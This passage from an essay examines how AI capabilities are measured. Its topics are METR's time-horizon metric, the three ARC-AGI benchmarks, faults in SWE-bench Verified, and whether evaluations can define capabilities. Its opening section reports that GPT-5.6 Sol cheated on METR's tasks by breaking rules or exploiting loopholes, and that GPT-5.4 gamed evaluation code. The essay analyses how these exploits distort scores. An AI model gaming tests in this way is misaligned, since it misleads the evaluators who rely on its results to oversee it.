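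METR's next problem was how to score the attempts. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had tested before release. It detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested on the same agent software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes cheating as breaking the rules or taking advantage of loopholes. R&D World gives the results of three ways of treating those attempts:

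| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | about 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

Each way of scoring cheating has a drawback. Counting it as failure may understate what a system can do, since the system might have been able to complete the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the system with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes data on several of the longest tasks, and the confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The same problem had arisen on a smaller scale with GPT-5.4, whose estimate was 5.7 hours under the usual rule and 13 hours if its exploits counted as successes (Smith, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*).

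A strict operationist would say that the three scoring rules define three concepts, and that Sol's value for each is correct. METR said it didn't consider any of the numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. That statement makes sense only if Sol has a capability that the numbers could measure inaccurately, so METR is using the time horizon as an indicator of that capability, even if the word "operationalize" suggests a definition.

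In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

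METR used a different measure to investigate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR used Anthropic's own index, which combines benchmark scores, to estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

### Does human time measure difficulty?

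The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI systems. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the care that went into the tasks but called this premise flawed. Ord pointed out that some tasks, such as simple spatial reasoning, are quick for people but hard for AI systems, while others would take people an extremely long time but an AI system very little. Ord also thought, however, that the clear trend suggested METR was measuring something real.

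The best independent check is *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), in which two Berkeley statisticians reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems passed it, then compared this with the human time. Overall, human time was a good guide to difficulty, but a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for the systems than a 2-minute one. A rise in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Their curve also predicted results held back from the fit better than METR's did.

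This finding matters for claims about how fast AI is improving. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale of AI capability whose steps are all the same size, as degrees Celsius are. Michell made the same complaint about psychological tests. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, since METR's formula does not use release dates and could have given any pattern. But the horizon can keep doubling at a constant rate even if the systems' capabilities do not improve steadily.

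"Human time" also depends on which humans METR times. Kwa and colleagues tested AI systems on a small set of real changes to METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make these changes as the code's maintainers did. The systems performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times did. So a system with a five-hour horizon may only be able to do tasks that an expert who knows the code finishes in 17 minutes to an hour.

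Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that METR's tasks are so artificial, and its sample of human testers so small and unrepresentative, that the results tell us almost nothing of substance. The tasks do leave out much of ordinary work. They don't involve cooperating or competing with other agents, and mistakes usually have minor consequences. Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by scoring the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". Systems did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they had improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. Witkin's conclusion is too strong, because within the suite the time humans need for a task is a good predictor of whether systems succeed at it. But this doesn't show how the systems would do on tasks outside the suite.

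### Evidence from real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed on its own research tasks. The estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 percent to 35 percent.

If we fit METR's kind of curve to the two figures for each month, placing each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. It doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's rate. But it is much shorter than METR's horizons, since even METR's most cautious figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, was 11.3 hours. We would expect roughly this fivefold difference if OpenAI estimated times for its own researchers and METR timed outsiders. We would also expect it if real research were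 messier than METR's tasks, and the figures can't separate these explanations.

The same rough curve puts the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so it hardly grew. This extrapolates far from a line drawn through two points, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reaches a similar conclusion from more of the data. Naam puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and 9 minutes for Google. He says that benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer. Those estimates come from a rule of thumb that converts another index of AI capability into time horizons, not from METR's own measurements. He gives the longest 80% horizon on METR's chart as 4 hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure. Contractors' slower work could account for most or all of a gap that size, but it would not explain why the 80%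 horizon grew so slowly.

OpenAI's figures also vary widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Success was only 11 points lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour ones. Some of the variation by kind of work may come from length, if monitoring tasks are shorter, but length is probably not the main reason research tasks are hard for agents.

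Studies of people working with AI are less direct evidence. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports a METR trial in which experienced software developers worked 19 percent more slowly with early-2025 AI tools. The best systems at the time had time horizons of one to two hours. These results are compatible because the developers knew their code well and had to explain tasks to the AI and check its work, none of which the time horizon measures. The trial is evidence against converting a time horizon directly into working hours saved.

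METR has also tried a measure based on money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. METR gave agents up to $10,000 to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem that volunteers had already worked on for two years. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about three hours but made no real progress, and its apparent gains were random noise. The problem had no finished answer, only further improvements, and a person would need about 16 hours to find a one-percent speedup.

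### Applying the four tests

The time horizon does fairly well on independent evidence, because researchers can compare it with records of real work, and METR looked for such evidence in its own code from the start. But much of the evidence that agrees with it comes from similar tests. In April 2026, for example, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue 2026) used other capability scores to predict a horizon of 16 hours for Mythos before METR had published a result. The prediction fell within METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, but many other predictions would have too, and the other scores may share the time horizon's weaknesses. Evidence from real work is more independent, but if it disagrees with the time horizon, METR's supporters can attribute the disagreement to whose time was counted. They could test that explanation by timing outside contractors on a sample of OpenAI's research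 tasks.

METR is mostly careful about the range over which its time horizons apply. Kwa and colleagues say that a time horizon is always relative to a domain, a set of tasks and the skill of the people timed, and METR warned readers about values above 16 hours. But Kwa and colleagues also extended the trend to tasks that take people 167 hours, a month's work, when the best system's horizon was 110 minutes. They presented this as a forecast that might fail if the trend changed or didn't hold outside the task suite. Others have been less cautious. Naam reproduces an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available systems can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

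METR's 16-hour limit can be compared with Wedgwood's use of his scale, although METR does not make this comparison. Wedgwood trusted his scale far beyond the range in which he had checked it, whereas METR tells people not to trust its scale above 16 hours, where it has too few tasks to check it. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes also resembles the unevenness of Wedgwood's degrees. Finding out whether there is another flat stretch above 16 hours would require tasks of that length and reliable measurements of how long they take humans.

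METR met the demand for overlap by running the same models on the old and new suites, which showed that the change raised Opus 4.5's time horizon by about half an hour. The suites share many tasks, so their results could hardly have differed much, and this makes the comparison less reassuring. The original suite also lacked overlap in length between its shortest tasks, which take up to 30 seconds and come from one collection, and the rest, which take a minute or more and come from others. The systems' success rates jump at the boundary. To check whether this distorted the trend, Kwa and colleagues left out the short tasks and found that the trend for 2023 to 2025 agreed with the longer-term one.

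To its credit, METR published its reasons for changing tasks and for correcting the curve, and the correction made recent progress look slower. These revisions improved the measurement but did not change the idea that a task's difficulty is the time it takes a person. By contrast, the psychologists who studied implicit memory changed their concept as well as their tests.

The November update is closer to a change of that kind, because it separates tasks with checkable answers from those that require judgement. If systems keep doing badly on judgement tasks that take people no longer than the coding tasks the systems pass, a single time horizon for AI research will be misleading. METR could then keep the measure for software with checkable results, much as psychologists kept digit span for a narrower purpose.

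## Does provisional use justify defining AI capabilities by their evaluations?

METR has corrected the time horizon several times since 2025, which makes it a favourable case for the modern defence of operational definitions. Few other measures of AI capability get that much attention. Someone who wants to know whether a system can reason or write programs usually looks up its score on a benchmark, and the benchmark then serves as the definition of that ability, whether or not its makers intended that.

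### The case for starting from a test

The defence suits AI in one respect, because nobody has a developed theory of what these systems can do. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues write in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (2026) that researchers don't yet know which features of a mathematical problem make it hard for a language model. Feest would call this conceptual openness, and her reason for starting with a provisional test applies here too.

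Evaluations also produce surprising results. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on a yearly competition in abstract reasoning, describes neural networks that performed competitively without prior training on other material. They had only 7 million adjustable numbers, while large language models have billions. If "abstract reasoning" meant solving the competition's puzzles, these small networks would have it by definition. A researcher who treats the puzzles as provisional evidence can conclude that either abstract reasoning takes much less than she supposed or a narrow program can solve the puzzles without it.

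Researchers also replace their tests, often because the tests stop telling systems apart. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call this saturation. With their colleagues they looked for it in 60 benchmarks and found it in nearly half. They compare the gap between the top models with the statistical uncertainty in that gap. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top models are 1 percentage point apart and the uncertainty is about 3.4 points, so the ratio R is 0.30. The figures in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* fit the formula:

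S = e^(−R²)

This gives Math-500 a saturation index of 0.92, where 1 would mean that the test can't separate the top models at all. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions, R is 1.23 and the index is 0.22.

But saturation doesn't discredit a test. A 30-centimetre ruler is too short to show which of two tables is longer, but it still measures length. Researchers can replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one without learning anything about the capability. The defence needs cases in which they replaced a test because of something they had learned about the capability.

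### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks may provide such a case. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first one in 2019 along with a definition of intelligence that doesn't mention any test. He defined it, roughly, as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each puzzle in the benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted memorised knowledge to be little help, so that a good score would be evidence of learning.

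ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025. It kept the grid format but used puzzles that were harder for AI systems, partly to defeat programs that try out huge numbers of possible rules. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the year's most successful idea was the "refinement loop", in which a program proposes a solution to one puzzle, gets feedback and tries again.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, was released in March 2026 and replaced the grid puzzles with games. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, explains that a system has to explore an unfamiliar game, infer its rules and goals, and plan its actions without instructions. At first the best systems could do almost none of this. Paul, in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, reports that scores fell from 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

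*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmarks, reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores that low give very little information, so ARC Prize's staff went through 160 recordings of the games alongside the systems' written reasoning to see how the scores had come about. Feest would approve of this. It is exploration in Feest and Devezer's sense, since the staff were using the test to find out what the systems were doing, as well as to rank them.

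### One system, two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in one set-up and 99.9 percent in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the set-ups differ in what the model keeps from one request to the next. In the Standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test), Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations, so Astra can reuse earlier work.

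OpenAI had drawn attention to this difference in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that OpenAI's researchers were puzzled when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the games, because it had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. They turned on retained reasoning and compaction, and Sol's scores tripled. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got beyond the first with the official harness. Daniell had argued against Wedgwood's clay in much the same way, by comparing its readings with what chemists already knew about silver. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra later showed a large effect too.

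*OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved in both set-ups, the adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and were about 3.7 times as fast. So Astra probably spent much of its effort in the Standard harness working out things it had already worked out.

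A strict operationist would say that the two harnesses define two capabilities, and she would be partly right, because the conditions differ. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because it treats all their models alike. Sol scored 7.8 percent in it, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 with Sol's 7.8 without saying that the numbers came from different set-ups. The adapter is better for finding out what Astra can do with the software OpenAI built for it.

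The same problem affects a definition proposed by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports their view that a system has a capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". Astra was apparently trying in both set-ups, so to apply the definition we also have to say what the system may remember while it tries.

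ARC Prize did not claim that Astra had general intelligence, although the benchmark's name includes "AGI", for artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra had taken fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The words "on the benchmark" limit the claim to the test, as Vessonen recommends. ARC Prize could withhold the larger claim only because it thinks there is more to general intelligence than the test.

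A critic could object that this makes the test one-sided. If a low score shows that a system lacks general intelligence and a high score shows only that we need another test, no result can count as evidence that a system has it. That is a fair worry about any series of benchmarks. ARC Prize could answer it by stating, before it releases the next version, what a score near 100 percent would give people reason to believe.

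### A harder test or a revised concept?

The second version of the test was mostly a harder form of the first. The third changed what the test requires, because test-takers must explore and work out the goal, which they didn't have to do in the earlier grid puzzles. Psychologists made a similar change when they began to count skill learning, as well as priming, as a sign of implicit memory.

But Chollet's 2019 definition already covers all three versions. A system that learns a new game in a few moves is learning a new skill efficiently, and so is one that works out the rule behind some grids. His concept has stayed roughly the same, while people have changed their view of which performances are good evidence for it. Meehl would say that researchers had added to the list of indicators. This supports using tests provisionally but not defining intelligence by them, because the series makes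 sense only if all three versions are attempts to measure something that none of them defines.

The series is weaker on overlap. The fall in scores on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show which of the changes caused it. Systems may have failed because they couldn't work out the goal, because they explored badly, or because they forgot what they had found. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing intermediate versions. If they told a system the goal of each game and its score rose steeply, they would know that finding the goal was the obstacle. Comparing the two harnesses is in effect a similar experiment on memory, and the result suggests that forgetting caused a good part of the failure.

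### How long a faulty test can stand for a capability

Critics of operational definitions can point to SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024. It is a set of 500 real programming problems that human engineers had checked. To solve each problem, a system has to change code so that it passes hidden tests. AI companies soon quoted their scores as evidence of general programming ability. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a results table in which Anthropic used SWE-bench to represent "agentic coding" and GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, to represent graduate-level reasoning.

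In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, are faulty. Paul cites a score of 93.9 percent, which means the system failed only about 30 problems and must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones. It may have solved them correctly, because a test that rejects some correct solutions can accept others, or it may have memorized the published answers. Either way, the last few points of progress on this benchmark are poor evidence of better programming.

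Defenders can reply that the process worked, since researchers found and reported the faults, but anyone could have found them in 2024 by reading the tests. The faults did little harm while the best systems were solving fewer than half of the problems, because those systems were still failing many sound ones. They began to matter when scores got close to the top, and by then people had been using the benchmark to represent programming ability for well over a year. Someone who had defined programming ability as passing these tests would have had no reason to audit them.

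### Training towards the test

An experimenter's hopes don't affect how mercury expands, but AI developers use benchmark results to choose training data and decide which version of a model to keep. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC-AGI results in their model documentation in 2025. Publishing these results gives each company a reason to want higher scores. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that if a benchmark doesn't measure the capability a company cares about, further training may become "teaching to the test".

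Chang's account of thermometry assumes that temperature itself does not change as scientists improve their thermometers. In a hypothetical AI case, the system being measured does change. A company finds that systems scoring 60 percent on its programming benchmark succeed on about half of its customers' tasks. It then trains its next system on thousands of exercises in the style of the benchmark. The new system scores 85 percent but succeeds on only 55 percent of customers' tasks. The benchmark is the same, but the company can no longer use the old results to interpret scores.

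Schmon concludes in *Measuring the Ruler* that researchers have to validate a benchmark together with each system they test, because the same score can support different conclusions about systems with different training histories. Schmon proposes that papers introducing benchmarks include a short report on the assumptions behind such conclusions. Regnault's task was easier because he could apply what he learned from one mercury thermometer in ordinary glass to others of the same make.

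Training towards a test isn't always a fault. Learner drivers practise for the driving test, and most of them learn to drive. This works because the test is a sample of real driving, on roads the examiner can vary. A programming benchmark could work the same way if its problems were varied enough and new to the system. Researchers can check whether a particular benchmark does by giving the system fresh problems.

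Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that success on a benchmark gradually changes what researchers mean by the capability being tested. When systems succeed on a benchmark for reasoning, researchers build more systems like them, and come to mean by "reasoning" whatever the benchmark can detect. This goes further than Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it, but the thing it is meant to measure stays the same. If Kalaitzidis is right, a whole field can become operationist without anyone having argued for it.

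Kalaitzidis supports this with argument and one worked example, not a history of how researchers have used the word, so it is hard to say how often it happens. Something similar happened to digit span in psychology textbooks. But OpenAI still had an idea of the capability separate from the score when it gave up on SWE-bench Verified, as did ARC Prize when it declined to call Astra generally intelligent.

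### Thresholds that have to stay put

Thermometer makers could revise their scales whenever they found a fault, and the worst result was some confusion in the literature. But AI companies and governments want to attach consequences to scores. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as one indicator for classifying models by systemic risk, and that developers of models in the higher class have many more obligations. Akhtar and Reuel say that regulation needs stable measurement tools, but that benchmarks become less able to distinguish between systems over time.

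Suppose a law had placed extra duties on any model with a time horizon above five hours. Claude Opus 4.5 would have crossed that threshold when METR changed its tasks in January 2026, although the model hadn't changed. If the law had instead set a threshold of 80 percent on ARC-AGI-3, whether it covered Astra would have depended on which of two harnesses was used.

A regulator could avoid this by freezing the test, but then developers would know exactly what to train for, or what to avoid doing well on. A better solution is to separate the threshold from the concept. The regulator can adopt a rule that names the test version, the harness and the score, and use it only to determine when certain duties apply, much as psychiatrists use a Hamilton score for remission. When the test changes, the regulator can run the same systems on both versions to find the new score that corresponds to the old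 threshold, as psychiatrists did with their two depression scales. However, the conversion may not hold for long if systems are trained towards one of the tests.

Such a rule helps only if people remember that it is a rule. Falling just below the line doesn't make a model safe, so the regulator still needs separate evidence of what the model can do.

### Limiting the claim to what the score supports

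Several recent papers propose ways to use scores without defining the capability by them. Salaudeen and colleagues come closest to allowing such a definition. They distinguish a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, from a construct, which they can't. Accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. If a system answers 15 of 20 questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is reasonable evidence that it will do well on the textbook questions, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert.

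If a claim is only about the thing measured, the researcher does not have to show that the test captures a separate construct. She still has to show that her questions cover the subject and that the result holds outside the test conditions. Salaudeen and colleagues reach this position through work on educational testing, but it is very close to Vessonen's advice to name the test in the claim. They also accept that a score can help predict something even if nobody agrees on what it measures.

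Paul makes a different distinction, between ranking systems and saying what they can do. A benchmark needs only consistent results to rank systems, but its results must generalise beyond the benchmark to support a claim about a capability. He found that systems kept nearly the same order across 264,761 reworded questions. When researchers changed the structure of the problems, scores fell, as they did between the last two versions of ARC-AGI. Two models differed about fortyfold in their sensitivity to rewording, even though both scored 100 percent.

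His figures for programming are less clear. Scores fell from 93.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8 percent on its successor, SWE-bench Pro, but the systems stayed in the same order. The drop may mean only that the new problems are harder, just as a high jumper who always clears 1.80 metres may fail at 2 metres. Since the order did not change, the two benchmarks probably measure something in common, which is more than a claim about rankings alone would allow.

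### How wording and theory change the result

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, are less confident that rankings hold. They gave eight tasks to seven small open models. One task asks how a typical person would judge cause and intention. For example, Brown needs a six to win a dice game and happens to roll a six, and the model has to say whether he rolled it intentionally. Jo and Wilson asked each question in 20 versions with different wording or formatting. A model's accuracy on the original questions could be higher or lower than its average over the new versions, by up to 15 percentage points. On the cause and intention task, a smaller model scored higher than a larger one in two model families with the original wording, but lower when scores were averaged over the new versions.

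This is compatible with Paul's finding. He measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of systems and −1 when they disagree on every pair. Seven models make 21 pairs. If rewording reverses one pair, τ is (20 − 1)/21, or 0.90. If it reverses two, τ is (19 − 2)/21, or 0.81. So τ can be high over hundreds of thousands of questions even if rewording reverses some pairs on particular tasks, and those reversals may matter to a customer choosing between two similar models.

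Jo and Wilson's main point is that researchers can't read a capability off a score without a theory of how the one produces the other. Most benchmarks just average the answers, which assumes that errors average out to zero. For people this is often reasonable, but a model may do consistently worse on one phrasing. Jo and Wilson therefore add a term for the wording:

score = capability + effect of wording + random error

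A benchmark that asks each question in only one wording can't separate the first two terms. Asking each question in many wordings helps, as long as they are typical of how people would ask it.

Other theories give different answers from the same data. Item response theory, which psychologists use for many standardised exams, estimates ability from the difficulty of the questions as well as the number of right answers. One of the models was equally accurate at picking out words in a category and at spotting sarcasm, but this method gave it a lower ability at sarcasm because the sarcasm questions were easier. Two other methods, which broke performance down into skills, disagreed about the models' social reasoning because one could attribute wrong answers about films to poor knowledge of the world, while the other could attribute them only to poor social reasoning.

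Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to report which theory they used, what a higher score is supposed to mean, and whether their conclusions still hold under another theory. This would make the assumptions behind a provisional definition visible, as Feest and Devezer recommend for psychology. Jo and Wilson don't say which theory is correct, and their proposal includes no method for choosing between theories that disagree.

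### Finding out what makes a task hard

Voudouris and colleagues think researchers can do better by asking what kind of property a capability is. They classify it as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, which we describe by saying what would happen if something struck it. A glass in a cupboard is fragile even if nobody ever breaks it. Similarly, a system's arithmetic ability concerns how it would do on problems of varying difficulty, including ones it is never given.

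They compare an average benchmark score to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea with eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate, somebody's hand and tubes of unknown liquids. If five of the eight respond, the tea has a "temperature" of 62.5 percent. Hotter tea gets a higher number, but the number depends on which indicators happened to be available.

A proper measurement, in their view, has three steps:

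1. Propose which features of the situation affect success.
2. Define and measure those features without looking at how the system performs.
3. Vary them and record how the probability of success changes.

For arithmetic, a researcher might propose the number of steps, the number of digits and how much carrying a problem requires. She can count all of these before she tests any system. Suppose she finds that a system solves 95 percent of two-step problems and 10 percent of ten-step ones (invented figures). The system would score 78 percent on a benchmark with 80 two-step problems and 20 ten-step problems, but 27 percent if the proportions were reversed. She learns much more from the success rate at each number of steps, which is the same in both cases, than from either total.

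Voudouris and colleagues use operational definitions for the difficulty of a task rather than for the capability. They criticise researchers who estimate difficulty only from which systems fail at a task, since "difficult" then means whatever systems fail at. METR avoids this circularity by timing how long people take to complete each task, but this measure doesn't explain what makes the longer tasks harder.

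They also apply Chang's history of temperature to AI evaluation, citing *Inventing Temperature* for the idea that researchers can begin with a false theory and correct it if they state it openly. (They call the false theory of heat phlogiston, but phlogiston was a theory of burning. Haüy and Dalton believed in caloric.) Nobody can safely ask a system to design a virus to see whether it succeeds, so they suggest testing it on harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolating. The history of temperature shows the risk in this proposal, because Wedgwood's extrapolation was wrong by thousands of degrees. Engineers can estimate when a beam will break because they have broken many other beams, but evaluators can't safely run the equivalent tests of dangerous capabilities.

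### Placing the capability among others

A researcher who has measured arithmetic this way may still wonder whether it is related to reasoning. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, uses Cronbach and Meehl's networks to address this question. He rejects Borsboom's requirement that the attribute exist and cause the scores, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. He also thinks theories that focus on how people use and interpret scores explain too little about what the tests measure. In a network, "reasoning" gets its meaning from its relations to particular tasks and to other capabilities, such as working memory.

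Freiesleben wants researchers to draw up the network before they build any benchmark. They then design benchmarks for simple tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, combine the results into a score for reasoning, and check whether that score is related to the other scores as the network predicts. If a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which some studies have reported, either a benchmark or the network is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. But he also allows researchers to revise the network, which he says changes the meaning of the construct.

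That makes his account the closest of these to Feest's, although he doesn't cite her. It gives researchers a way to change a concept for a stated reason. He proposes starting with a network that psychologists have established for people, so that "reasoning" keeps roughly the meaning readers expect. The drawback is that a mismatch may then show only that language models aren't like people. It may also be hard to show that two capabilities are distinct, because larger and newer models tend to do better at almost everything, so scores on any two benchmarks will rise together. One advantage over psychology is that a researcher can give the same model hundreds of tests without fatigue affecting the scores.

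Kalaitzidis proposes a stricter test, in which researchers state the capability, work out from theory what mechanism it requires, and accept a benchmark only if a system without that mechanism can't pass it. He applies this to a 2026 proposal for "autonomous learning" by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik. They would compare how many attempts a system and a person need to learn a new task, and how many hours of speech a system and a child need to learn a language. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could match people on both measures without learning from its surroundings in the way the proposal describes. He suggests cutting off the feedback from the environment to see whether the system learns less well.

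That is a good experiment, and it works like the converging operations of Garner and colleagues. As a general rule, though, his standard requires too much too early. A researcher has to know which mechanism makes up a capability before she can build a test that only systems with that mechanism pass, and with AI she is usually still trying to identify the mechanism. He does say that researchers should reject his method if ordinary benchmarks predict how systems behave in new conditions as well as his do.

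### When each side is right

The defenders are right about the early stage of an inquiry, when a team needs some way to tell whether anything has changed. A developer comparing two training methods over a week can define programming ability as passing a set of programming problems, provided that she compares the methods under the same conditions and reports the result as a score on those problems. Someone studying a behaviour that nobody has described before can also define it by a test, if she looks at how the systems got their scores, as ARC Prize did with its 160 recordings. In both cases a bad definition does little harm, and the people using it can notice that it is bad.

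The defence of provisional use also holds for a measure that has been in use longer, if the people responsible keep testing it against something else. This requires more for AI than it did for temperature. Evaluators have to repeat the checks for each new generation of systems, because developers may have trained the latest one towards the test. They also have to report the harness and any other conditions that affect the score, and find out why scores changed when they introduce a new version of the test.

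The critics are right when a company tells a hospital or a government that its system can reason and offers a benchmark score as proof. Buyers want to know how the system will do on their own problems, and they can't learn that from the company's definition or its willingness to revise it. The critics are also right when a benchmark is replaced only because scores have reached the top, without anyone asking whether it measured what its name says. And if a score triggers legal duties, its use as a rule has to be justified by how many dangerous systems it would miss and how many harmless ones it would catch, and calling the score a provisional definition of danger doesn't provide those numbers.
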